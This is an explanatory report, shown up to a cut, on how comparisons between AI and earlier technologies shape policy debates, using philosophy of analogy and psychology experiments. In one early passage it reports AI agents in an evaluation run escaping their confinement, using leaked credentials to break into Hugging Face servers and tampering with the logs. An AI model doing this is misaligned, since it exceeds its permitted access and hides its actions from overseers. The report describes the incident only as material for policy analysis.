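# When comparisons with earlier technologies mislead debates about AI risk

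## The comparisons and what they are used to argue

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), politicians, company heads and researchers often compare AI to earlier technologies such as the internet, the printing press, electricity, the calculator or nuclear weapons. They infer from the older case what AI will do or how governments should treat it. This is argument by analogy, in which people reason that because two things are alike in known respects, something true of one is also true of the other. The familiar case is the source of the analogy, and the new case, here AI, is its target.

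The choice of comparison can matter a good deal to an argument about AI policy. On 23 September 2026, at a UN Security Council meeting on AI convened by France, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports his argument that "just as with the atom back then" the international community must now regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or set up new global governance. The day before, President Donald Trump had offered a comparison for that position, telling the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

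Barrot's comparison supports international control, and Trump's supports governments keeping out of the way. Neither man relied on the comparison alone (Trump also spoke of keeping America's lead over China). Trump used the Industrial Revolution to describe something to protect, but a day later Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it to describe an outcome to avoid. He told the council that AI could be like a new renaissance or like "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray", as ABC News reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A comparison therefore settles little until the speaker also says which part of the history is supposed to repeat.

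### What people fear from AI and what they want done

Most of the current argument is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code, and about the agents that companies build on them. An agent here means a system that can choose and carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one, whether or not it is conscious.

The harms people worry about fall roughly into four kinds. Misuse is harm from people using AI badly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. An accident is when a system fails at the job its makers gave it. In May 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus told American senators about one in which a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist (hearing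 transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

Misalignment is harm from AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In 2026 several AI firms disclosed that their models had hacked into outside companies and government websites. In the best-known case, described in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), agents in an evaluation run got past the barriers meant to confine them, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of the company Hugging Face, and tampered with the logs. It is debatable whether this was misalignment or an accident, and the line between the two is not sharp. The larger fear is that people will no longer be able to correct AI systems at all. That fear grows with self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. More than 20 researchers warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence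 explosion", according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026).

The fourth kind, social disruption, can happen even if nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, called the loss of huge numbers of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. Altman and Amodei both warned the Security Council against letting the power of AI become concentrated in one company or country.

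A comparison may apply to one of these harms but not to another. The comparison with nuclear weapons applies to the risk that AI falls into the wrong hands, but not to the risk that an AI system has the wrong aims, because a warhead has no aims.

The policies in dispute range from almost no regulation to prohibition. In September 2026 AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for light-touch regulation, with few rules in advance, private firms leading, and the law intervening after specific harms. Senator Josh Hawley wants a statute that makes AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have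 called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council for licensing (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The strictest proposal, a bill from Sanders, would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

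### Who compares AI with what

Advocates of light rules tend to compare AI to the internet. Senator Ted Cruz likens the present to the early 1990s and cites the Clinton administration's light-touch approach, Fox Business reports in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Advocates of early action draw on much the same history, but compare AI to social media. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment", which had led to predators and toxic content. Marcus agreed that lawmakers had acted too slowly.

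At that hearing, Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power among ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". Altman answered that AI could be "a printing press moment", and in the same statement suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability. He made the gentler comparison while suggesting one of the stricter policies, and he based the case for licensing on the risks of increasingly powerful models, not on the comparison.

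People who want strict control of AI still usually compare it to nuclear weapons, but they do not always draw sweeping conclusions. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper mentioned nuclear weapons alongside aircraft, which need approval before they enter service, and concluded only that Congress should look at what basic safeguards AI requires. Other speakers use an institution as their model. Marcus suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, for research on AI safety, and Blumenthal pointed to international cooperation over genetics.

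People who call AI the new electricity expect it to spread through the whole economy. The calculator is the most modest comparison. *Metaphors for AI*, a review of this research on the blog Making Science Public, ranks metaphors by how human they make AI seem, with the calculator at the bottom and the golem at the top.

Two very common comparisons don't refer to a particular invention. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the 2023 hearing that AI is "just a tool", and Hawley said of AI agents in 2026 that "at the end of the day, they're a product". People make these comparisons mainly because they place AI in a class for which the law already has rules.

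### Explaining, forecasting and justifying a rule

People use these comparisons for three purposes. The first is simply to explain. When Marcus told the senators that companies had built machines "like bulls in a china shop", he was summing up his earlier complaint that the systems were powerful, reckless and hard to control. Whether that complaint is right depends on evidence about the systems, not on how bulls behave.

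A comparison used to make a forecast needs a closer match between the technologies. Altman told the same hearing that AI, like all technological revolutions, would have a large effect on jobs, and that better jobs would follow. The implied argument is that earlier revolutions destroyed some jobs and created others, and that AI will do the same because it is another such revolution. Marcus agreed that new technologies had always brought new professions, but said that past performance is no guarantee and that "this one's going to be different". His reason was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, would eventually replace a large fraction of human work. If so, machines would no longer leave plenty for people to do, which is what had kept producing new jobs. The two men therefore disagreed about whether AI is comparable to the earlier revolutions,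 not about how those revolutions had affected jobs.

Using a comparison to justify a rule requires still more assumptions. The argument from the internet to light regulation of AI assumes that the internet turned out well on balance, that light regulation was part of the reason, and that the same treatment would work again. The first claim is a value judgement, the second is about cause and effect, and the third is a forecast. Cruz and Blumenthal disagree about the first. Blumenthal listed Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post, among past mistakes. Both assume that AI resembles the internet, so asking whether it does would do little to settle which of them has the better argument.

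Only the forecast and the justification are arguments, because they have premises someone can check, but an explanation can easily become one of them. Altman told the senators to think of his company's model GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", which sounds like a description. He added that people have a great deal of control over how they use it, which is a claim about safety. Montgomery moved from calling AI "just a tool" to proposing that Congress regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. That inference holds only if the tool does nothing its user did not ask for, and AI agents have made this less certain than it looked in 2023.

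### Maas's survey of 55 analogies

The fullest inventory of such comparisons comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collected 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate, without claiming that the list was complete, and noted what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. He treats metaphor and analogy as more or less the same thing, and sorts his collection into five groups:

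- essence, or what AI is (software, a brain, an alien);
- operation, or how it works (an autonomous system, an agent, a pattern-matcher);
- relation, or how people stand towards it (a tool, an animal, a slave);
- function, or what people can use it for (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity);
- impact, or its unintended risks, benefits and side effects (a pollutant, a revolutionary technology).

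Maas places both electricity and nuclear weapons in the function group. Under electricity he lists wide usability, returns to scale and effects on inequality, and under nuclear weapons he lists geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. He puts independence from human control in the operation group, under "autonomous system". So two of the most popular historical comparisons, one reassuring and one alarming, are both about what people do with AI. Arguing from either one does not yet address what AI might do unprompted.

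Maas argues that analogies affect policymaking at several stages. First, they influence what inventors build and investors fund. The phrase "computer on wheels", for example, helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its early model. Second, they influence which academic fields study a technology and with what methods. Third, they affect what reaches the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines emphasized the visceral injuries these weapons cause, and had more success than those who later tried the same approach with "killer robots". Fourth, they frame the choice of policy, as when early debates on nanotechnology drew comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms.

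The stakes are easiest to see in the last stage, legislation and the courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators call the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Some on the other side compare them to an art inspector who measures everything without copying anything. Copyright law treats the two very differently. Similarly, a chatbot's maker may have some protection from liability under Section 230 if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but probably not if the court sees it as a producer of content.

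The effect of the words themselves is harder to establish. Maas links the American armed forces' habit of speaking of "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, to the growth of their role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. That is plausible, but the armed forces had other reasons to be interested in computer networks, and a single case cannot show what they would have done if they had used a different term. His cases are good evidence that analogies are present at every stage of policymaking, but weaker evidence of how much they influence it.

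Maas holds that an analogy "cannot be 'wrong,'" only "more tenuous and more or less suitable" for some purpose or set of values. He recommends that policymakers ask which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, and what other metaphor they might have chosen. Sinha argues instead that both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hype rest on "broken metaphors", and that good regulation has to start by dismantling them. Sinha has a point, since one can describe what the software did in the Hugging Face case, including the stolen credentials and altered logs, without mentioning rogue minds. But Sinha's own replacement, a "probabilistic text-prediction engine", is close to the pattern-matcher on Maas's list, and it too emphasizes some features (unreliability) and obscures others (what the system can do once someone connects it to tools). This gives some support to Maas's doubt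 that anyone can do without analogies altogether.

### When a comparison misleads

Maas also writes that analogies can mislead by missing a key trait of a technology or by attributing traits it lacks. This is consistent with his view that analogies are never simply wrong, if the fault lies in the inference and not in the comparison itself. In this report, a comparison misleads when it makes a conclusion seem better supported than the relevant similarities justify. A similarity is relevant if it helped produce the outcome with the earlier technology. Philosophers have developed formal tests for this.

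A comparison misleads only about a particular conclusion. Hawley's remark that AI agents are a product is an example. Manufacturers are liable for reckless design because they control the design and could have taken more care. The same is true of AI developers, so the comparison supports holding them liable too. It gives much less support to the idea that ordinary product-safety law would be enough. Maas points out that the product frame leaves out risks during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an evaluation run, so the harm didn't depend on a customer buying anything.

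How well the nuclear comparison works also depends on what a speaker uses it to argue. Hickenlooper used it only to show that putting safeguards on dangerous technology in advance is not unusual, and it is adequate for that. Barrot used it to argue that the whole international community has a duty, which requires AI and nuclear technology to have much more in common than the capacity for disaster.

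Under this definition, a misleading comparison can still have a true conclusion. Light regulation might turn out to suit AI even if the internet is poor evidence for it, and strict control might be wise even if AI is little like a bomb. The definition also doesn't require intent to deceive. In an interview with Farrar (2026), *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, asks why governments should treat AI differently from other products. In the same answer, he says that truly autonomous agents concern him and that he hopes the Hugging Face episode was a wake-up call. He makes the comparison in good faith and himself points out where it may fail.

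## What an argument by analogy claims and how it can fail

Philosophers usually write an argument by analogy in three lines, with S for the source and T for the target:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So, plausibly, T has Q as well, or something like it.

The philosopher Paul Bartha gives this form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). One of his examples is an argument Thomas Reid published in 1785. Reid observed that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and get their light from it, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that living creatures inhabit them too. Altman's 2023 argument that AI would bring better jobs has the same form. Earlier technological revolutions are the source, AI is the target, and Q is the arrival of better jobs.

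An argument by analogy can have a false conclusion even when both its premises are true. This also applies to most reasoning about the future, so it is no reason to reject them all. But good and bad arguments by analogy have the same form, so readers can't tell them apart by form alone.

### Hesse's table and Keynes's terms

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Reid's argument, applied to Mars, looks like this:

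| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

Hesse called the likenesses and differences that run across the table "horizontal relations". Her "vertical relations" run down a single column and connect the features of one thing with each other. If having a moon helps to make a planet habitable, for example, that is a vertical relation in the Earth's column. Reid's argument has plenty of horizontal relations but is weak on the vertical one, because it is unclear why a planet that turns on its axis and has a moon should be more likely to have life.

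Some analogies have hardly any horizontal relation. Nappo (2021) recalls Hesse's example of someone who compares a state and its citizens to a father and his son. A state is not much like a father, except that the speaker thinks both protect someone and deserve obedience. The speaker assumes this likeness in making the argument, so it can hardly count as independent evidence. Calling AI a tool and then inferring that its users control it comes close to this, since being under the user's control is a large part of what makes something a tool.

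The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *Induction and Analogy*, named the two kinds of horizontal relation. He called the features that two things share the positive analogy, and the features that only one of them has the negative analogy. He also distinguished the known analogy from the total analogy, which only complete knowledge would reveal. A third term, neutral analogy, covers the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Q starts out in the neutral analogy, because nobody would need to argue that the target has Q if they already knew it did. With a new technology the neutral analogy is large, and people who like a comparison can easily treat it as positive.

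### Why counting likenesses fails

The obvious way to judge an analogy is to count the similarities and differences between the things compared. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that every resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. Logic textbooks still teach that an analogy gets stronger with more similarities and weaker with more differences.

Peter Achinstein showed in 1964 what is wrong with such a rule. Take the relation "has the same colour as" between swans, and the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) between line segments. Logically the two relations behave alike:

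- every swan has the same colour as itself, and every segment is congruent with itself;
- if one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and so with segments;
- if one matches a second and the second a third, the first matches the third.

Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. The rule implies that this gives us at least a slight reason to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups too. It gives us no reason to expect that, because these similarities have nothing to do with why swans flock.

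One can repair the rule by counting only relevant likenesses, but then the result depends entirely on judging which likenesses are relevant. Bartha points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this judgement depends on the subject and the details of each argument, so no simple rule is likely to replace it. It is also unclear how to count likenesses. Orbiting the sun and getting light from it might be two likenesses or one, and anyone who wants a longer list can split the items further.

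Adding more sources runs into a similar problem. Keynes wrote g(φ, f) for the generalization that everything with feature φ also has feature f. Suppose that all the known cases also share some further feature, φ₁, which the generalization ignores. Then φ₁ might be what f really depends on. A new case that has φ and f but lacks φ₁ removes the suspicion, while a new case that has φ₁ like all the others leaves it where it was. A single case that is very different from the rest can therefore be worth more than a large number of similar ones. (Keynes did allow that numbers help when we know the cases badly, since a larger set is more likely to differ in ways we haven't noticed.)

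In the argument about jobs, φ₁ is the circumstance Marcus pointed to, that machines still left people plenty to do. If all the earlier technological revolutions shared this circumstance, listing more of them adds very little support to the argument.

Keynes also showed that adding to a conclusion never makes it more probable. The probability that everything with φ has both f₁ and f₂ is the probability that everything with φ has f₁, multiplied by the probability that everything with both φ and f₁ also has f₂. Neither probability can exceed 1, so their product can't exceed the first. Altman predicted both a large effect on jobs and better jobs afterwards. The history of technology may support the first prediction much more strongly than the two together.

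### Matching structure instead of features

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory is an alternative to treating an analogy as a list of likenesses. According to the theory, people who draw an analogy match relations between things and mostly ignore what each thing is like on its own. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) illustrate this with the comparison between the solar system and the atom. The sun attracts the planet and is more massive than it, and together these facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. This causal system carries over to the nucleus and the electron. The sun is also yellow and hotter than the planet, but these facts do not carry over because they are not part of that system.

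Gentner calls the preference for connected systems over isolated facts systematicity. It also explains where new conclusions come from. Once people have lined up two systems, they fill gaps in the target with whatever occupies the same place in the source. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls the results candidate inferences and holds that people still have to evaluate them. The mapping must be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target, and, where the reasoner has a goal, they should be relevant to it. Her theory is best read as an account of how people form analogies. (Which sources come to mind in the first place is a separate matter, and one that psychologists have studied in experiments.)

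Systematicity can be a misleading test of how good an analogy is. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that there might be simple life on Mars. Mars is freezing today, like Antarctica, but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more fully than it matches ancient Mars. But cold is an obstacle to life, so the extra similarity makes life on present-day Mars less plausible, and ancient Mars is the better candidate.

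### Hesse's conditions and the case of heat

Hesse judged relevance by the relations within each column. Her causal condition requires that the features shared by source and target be causally connected to Q in the source, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The swan argument clearly fails this condition. Reid's argument about the planets fails too, unless someone can explain what moons and rotation contribute to life.

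Requiring a known causal link between the shared features and the inferred one may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, sulphurous smell and power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too. This was a good argument even though he knew of no cause that connected the twelve features with attraction to metal points. Bartha concludes that a strong correlation can sometimes substitute for a known cause.

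Franklin's case was unusually favourable, however. He found so many specific likenesses that they suggested lightning was electricity, whereas nobody thinks AI is the same thing as the internet. Even so, he ended his list with the words "Let the experiment be made" and didn't treat the matter as settled.

Hesse's other main condition is that an analogy fails once we learn that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. Her example is the comparison between heat and a flowing fluid, which greatly influenced the theory of heat conduction. The laws of the two have the same mathematical form, but the total amount of a fluid stays constant. Physicists later discovered that the total amount of heat does not, since heat can turn into mechanical work and work can turn into heat. For Hesse, this ended the analogy because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

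Bartha objects that nobody can say which differences are essential without knowing what the argument is meant to show. An engineer who wants to know how fast heat passes through a wall can still use the fluid equations, because almost none of the heat turns into work. The same analogy would fail in an argument about steam engines, which do turn heat into work.

Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is a good one, even though rectangles and boxes differ in essential ways, such as the number of dimensions.

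Whether a difference is relevant therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn. A difference is relevant if it removes what produced the result in the source, because the result then need not follow in the target. Most of the differences between AI and a nuclear weapon, for instance, do not undermine Hickenlooper's modest conclusion about safeguards.

Hesse also required that source and target share observable likenesses, but fewer people defend this requirement. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant. Physicists can reason from one to the other because the equations have the same form, even though a wire doesn't look much like a pipe.

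### Bartha's two demands

Bartha's articulation model keeps Hesse's attention to the columns but does not require the connections in them to be causal. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) states the model's two requirements. The first is a "prior association", a clearly stated connection within the source between the shared features and Q. This connection may be causal, statistical or explanatory, or it may be a mathematical proof. The second is a "potential for generalization", which means there is no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

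In the rectangle example, the perimeter is fixed, so the two sides x and y add up to a constant c. The area is then x(c − x), which is largest when x is half of c, making the sides equal and the rectangle a square. Writing out the proof shows what it relies on: the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and a calculus theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. Each of these has a counterpart for boxes whose edges have a fixed total length, so the argument about cubes is a good one and the extra dimension doesn't matter.

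The critical factors are the features of the source that the stated connection depends on. Bartha requires that at least one of them be known to be present in the target and that none be known to be absent. An analogy can meet these requirements even if we don't know whether the target has the other factors.

That standard is lenient, and Bartha takes meeting it to show only that Q is a serious possibility in the target. Someone who knew as little about the source as we now know about the target would have been wrong to dismiss Q, since Q turned out to be true there. We are in the same position with the target, so we would be wrong to dismiss Q too. The reasoning seems sound, but two comparisons with opposite conclusions can both meet the standard, because both outcomes can be serious possibilities. Hawley's question whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb may be an example.

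### Norton's objection to general forms

The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any theory of this type can succeed. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021), he calls the simple form "bare analogy" and notes that it has long been known to permit too many inferences. Hesse and Bartha added conditions to exclude the bad ones, but Norton argues that such conditions are never enough and that part of the assessment always depends on intuition.

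Norton argues that whether an analogy justifies its conclusion depends entirely on facts about the particular case. When Galileo looked at the moon through his telescope, he saw bright points ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth the rising sun lights up mountain peaks while the plains are still dark, so he inferred that the moon had mountains. Norton describes the "fact of analogy" here as the fact that straight rays of sunlight form shadows in the same way on both bodies. From that fact and the bright points, it follows that the moon has mountains, regardless of what else it has in common with the Earth.

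Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but he objects that people often reason by analogy before they have any such fact. In the nineteenth century, some physicists suggested that glowing hydrogen gives off light at separate frequencies much as a tuning fork gives off sound, and they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks and were trying to find out whether they do. The idea failed, but it was reasonable to try, and Bartha argues that Norton's theory can't explain why it was reasonable.

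Norton's demand is useful for comparisons between technologies because people must then state the generalization they are relying on, such as "new technologies create at least as much work as they destroy", and give evidence for it that covers AI. Few people who make these comparisons do so. Bartha is probably right that one can reasonably investigate an idea before meeting that demand, but acting on the idea as though it were established is much harder to defend.

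### Worth taking seriously, or probable

Bartha and Norton disagree partly about how much an analogy is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the word "plausibly" in the third line of the standard form. In the modal sense, a plausible claim has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, and this isn't a matter of degree. In the probabilistic sense, a claim's plausibility is its probability, which more evidence can raise or lower.

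When Joseph Priestley suggested in 1769 that electrical attraction follows an inverse square law, as gravity does, he used the analogy to pick one hypothesis out of a very large number that fitted the knowledge of the day. Asking how probable the analogy made that hypothesis would miss the point. Charles Darwin used analogy for both purposes. He wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he took it as a reason to test the hypothesis against a large number of facts.

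There is no agreed way to get from showing that something is a serious possibility to showing how likely it is. A speaker can therefore establish the first and then go on as if the thing were likely. People who warn about AI and people who reassure can both do this. If earlier panics about technology came to nothing, it is a serious possibility that the present worries will too, but showing that they probably will takes much more evidence. The same is true of comparisons between AI and the nuclear bomb. How much an argument must show depends on what the speaker wants done. A serious possibility is enough to justify research into a danger, but a permanent ban, or a decision to do without safeguards, requires an estimate of how likely the danger is. An analogy with a single source rarely provides that estimate, which is why forecasters prefer to work from frequencies in many past cases.

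### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton approached the subject from argumentation theory, the study of how people argue in practice. Theorists in this field describe common types of argument as schemes and attach to each a set of critical questions that probe its weak points. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives a scheme much like the standard form. One case is generally similar to another, a certain conclusion is acceptable in the first, and so it is acceptable in the second. He attaches three critical questions:

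1. Are there differences between the two cases that would undermine the similarity?
2. Is the conclusion right in the source case?
3. Is there another case that is also similar, but in which one should draw a different conclusion?

People arguing about AI often consider only the first question. A wrong answer to the second can do as much damage, and Cruz and Blumenthal disagree on the second when it comes to the internet.

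Walton's third question covers two different objections. In his wording, the other case resembles the source, and if its outcome was different, the shared features evidently don't guarantee the result. In his diagram of the argument, the other case resembles the target and so supports a counter-analogy, which is an argument of the same form for a different conclusion.

Macagno, Walton and Tindale, in *Analogical Arguments*, discuss a version of the scheme with a fourth question, whether the two cases really are similar in the respects cited. They point out that even these four questions don't determine which similarities and differences are important. To find that out, one has to go back to the columns of Hesse's table and ask what Q depended on.

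In law and policy, Q often depends on a reason rather than a cause. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, use the philosopher Marcello Guarini's distinction between predictive analogies, which make forecasts, and classificatory analogies, such as "AI agents are a product", which are meant to show that two cases deserve the same treatment.

A line of British cases shows how lawyers test such a claim. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee such harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not apply to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been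 able to examine it and knew about the defects. Although a crane is far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, the cases turned on whether the reason for the rule still held.

Walton and Hyra also warn that people should judge an analogy differently when they are trying to persuade each other of a view than when they have to choose a course of action. An analogy that is strong when used to persuade may lead people to act for the wrong reasons if they rely on it to make a decision. Barrot's remark about the atom may have been effective in a speech to the Security Council, but someone drafting an inspection treaty would need to know which features of nuclear technology made inspection possible.

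### A worked example

Walton discusses an example from a logic textbook by Patrick Hurley. Lucy wants a car that uses little fuel. Her friend Tom's new Chevrolet uses little fuel, so she considers buying a Chevrolet too. Hurley mentions features that the two cars might or might not share, and these fit into Hesse's table with Keynes's terms added.

| Feature | Tom's car (source) | Lucy's choice (target) | Analogy | Effect on fuel use |
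|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paint, tinted windows, vinyl upholstery, padded steering wheel | yes | yes | positive | little or none |
| Same weight, body shape and tyres | yes | yes | positive | large |
| Overdrive (an extra-high gear) | yes | no | negative | saves fuel at speed |
| Turbocharger | no | yes | negative | uncertain |
| Cautious driver on level streets | yes | unknown | neutral | saves fuel |
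| Low fuel use (Q) | yes | inferred | | |

Lucy's comparison has seven similarities and two differences, but four of the similarities are irrelevant. The other three, low weight, a smooth shape and suitable tyres, support her conclusion because they reduce the energy a car needs to move. So far the argument passes Bartha's tests, but the overdrive could still defeat it. If Tom drives mostly at speed and his low fuel use comes mainly from that gear, the car Lucy has in mind lacks a critical factor.

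Walton's second question raises the possibility that Tom's car uses little fuel because of how Tom drives. If he drives gently on level streets, the make of the car may matter little, and Lucy can expect the same result only if she drives that way too. Hurley supposes that three more of her friends have similar cars and also use little fuel. But all four friends drive cautiously on level streets, so by Keynes's reasoning the extra three hardly help to show whether the car or the driving is responsible. Lucy would learn more from one friend who drove fast in the hills and still used little fuel, or from a similar Chevrolet that used a lot. Walton's third question is about this last sort of case.

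All this makes the car worth considering, and Lucy can then borrow one for a week to find out the rest. Governments can't try out the long-run effects of AI in this way, which is partly why the debate about them relies so heavily on comparisons with the past.

### Questions for a comparison with AI

For a comparison between AI and an earlier technology, these tests come down to five questions:

1. What exactly is the conclusion? It may be a forecast or a rule, and the speaker may mean that it is probable or only that it is worth taking seriously.
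2. Did the earlier technology really turn out as the speaker assumes?
3. What produced that result? If nobody can say, the comparison is an illustration and gives the conclusion little support.
4. Are the same causes or reasons present with AI, known to be absent, or still unknown? The features most likely to remove them are AI's capacity to act without step-by-step instructions, the speed at which it improves, and its use in research on AI itself.
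5. Is there another technology, equally similar, with which things went differently?

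## How people choose comparisons and how far these sway them

Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into steps. In Gentner's account, a person first retrieves a familiar case (the source) from memory, then maps it onto the new case (the target) and evaluates the comparison. When knowledge of the source helps with the target, psychologists call this transfer. The tests that philosophers propose mostly concern evaluation, but experiments suggest that a good deal goes wrong earlier, during retrieval.

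### The general and the tumour

The classic experiments, in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue in their path, weaker rays harm neither, and the doctor cannot operate. A good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, and both needed prompting.

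Gick and Holyoak first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he sends small groups down many roads to attack together. Told to use the story as a hint, 76% of the students found all or part of the answer to the doctor's radiation problem, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. Another version of the story had the same kind of solution, but the general's problem was less like the doctor's, and 49% of the students who read it succeeded. People can map one case onto a very different one when told to, and they do it better when the two problems share more of their structure.

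They did much worse when nobody pointed out the connection. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated stories, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 who heard that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it (20%), and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the fortress story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting can't explain the gap.

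The last experiment left out the unrelated stories. After reading the fortress story, 41% of one group and 35% of another solved the problem without a hint. After a hint, 76% of the two groups combined had solved it.

These were small groups of students, but other studies have found the same pattern. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that about 10% of people typically solve the problem without a story, 30% solve it with a story, and a further 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison between students with and without a hint and also found that the hint helped significantly.

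### Why some comparisons come to mind more easily

The earlier cases people remember tend to resemble the new one on the surface, for example in setting or characters, whether or not they work the same way. Some researchers objected that laboratory memory tests are artificial, since people produce many more analogies when they have to persuade someone. But those people might have been inventing analogies instead of remembering them.

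Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked participants to argue a case about a situation with the same underlying structure as a popular film they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it didn't.

AI looks a lot like the internet on the surface, since both reach people through screens and some of the same companies sell them. If these experiments on other subjects also apply to AI, the internet should come to mind easily when people think about it. Nuclear weapons look nothing like a chatbot, so people who compare AI to them probably have a deeper likeness in mind, such as the capacity for disaster, or have heard someone else make the comparison.

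The internet may still be a good comparison. Gentner points out that things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike too, and that people get better at recalling cases by their structure as they gain expertise in a subject. But a comparison can come to mind quickly without being apt, and few people are expert in both AI and the history of regulation.

### How a comparison narrows the search

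A comparison also affects which other ideas people consider. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching medical answer, opening a way through the body to the tumour, breaks the rule against operating. Eight of the ten still suggested something like this, compared with 43% of the other students in that experiment.

Even a good analogy led students to offer fewer other ideas. Those who read about the converging troops offered 1.17 on average, compared with 2.12 among those given no story. Only 2% of those who read about the troops thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of those given no story.

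These figures show that the students searched more narrowly for answers, but not that they believed the bad ones, since the experimenters counted every suggestion, including those a student later rejected. A narrower search could matter in AI policy even if a comparison persuades nobody outright. Someone who starts from the atom bomb will probably think of inspections and treaties, and may never consider product liability.

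### Munich, Vietnam and irrelevant cues

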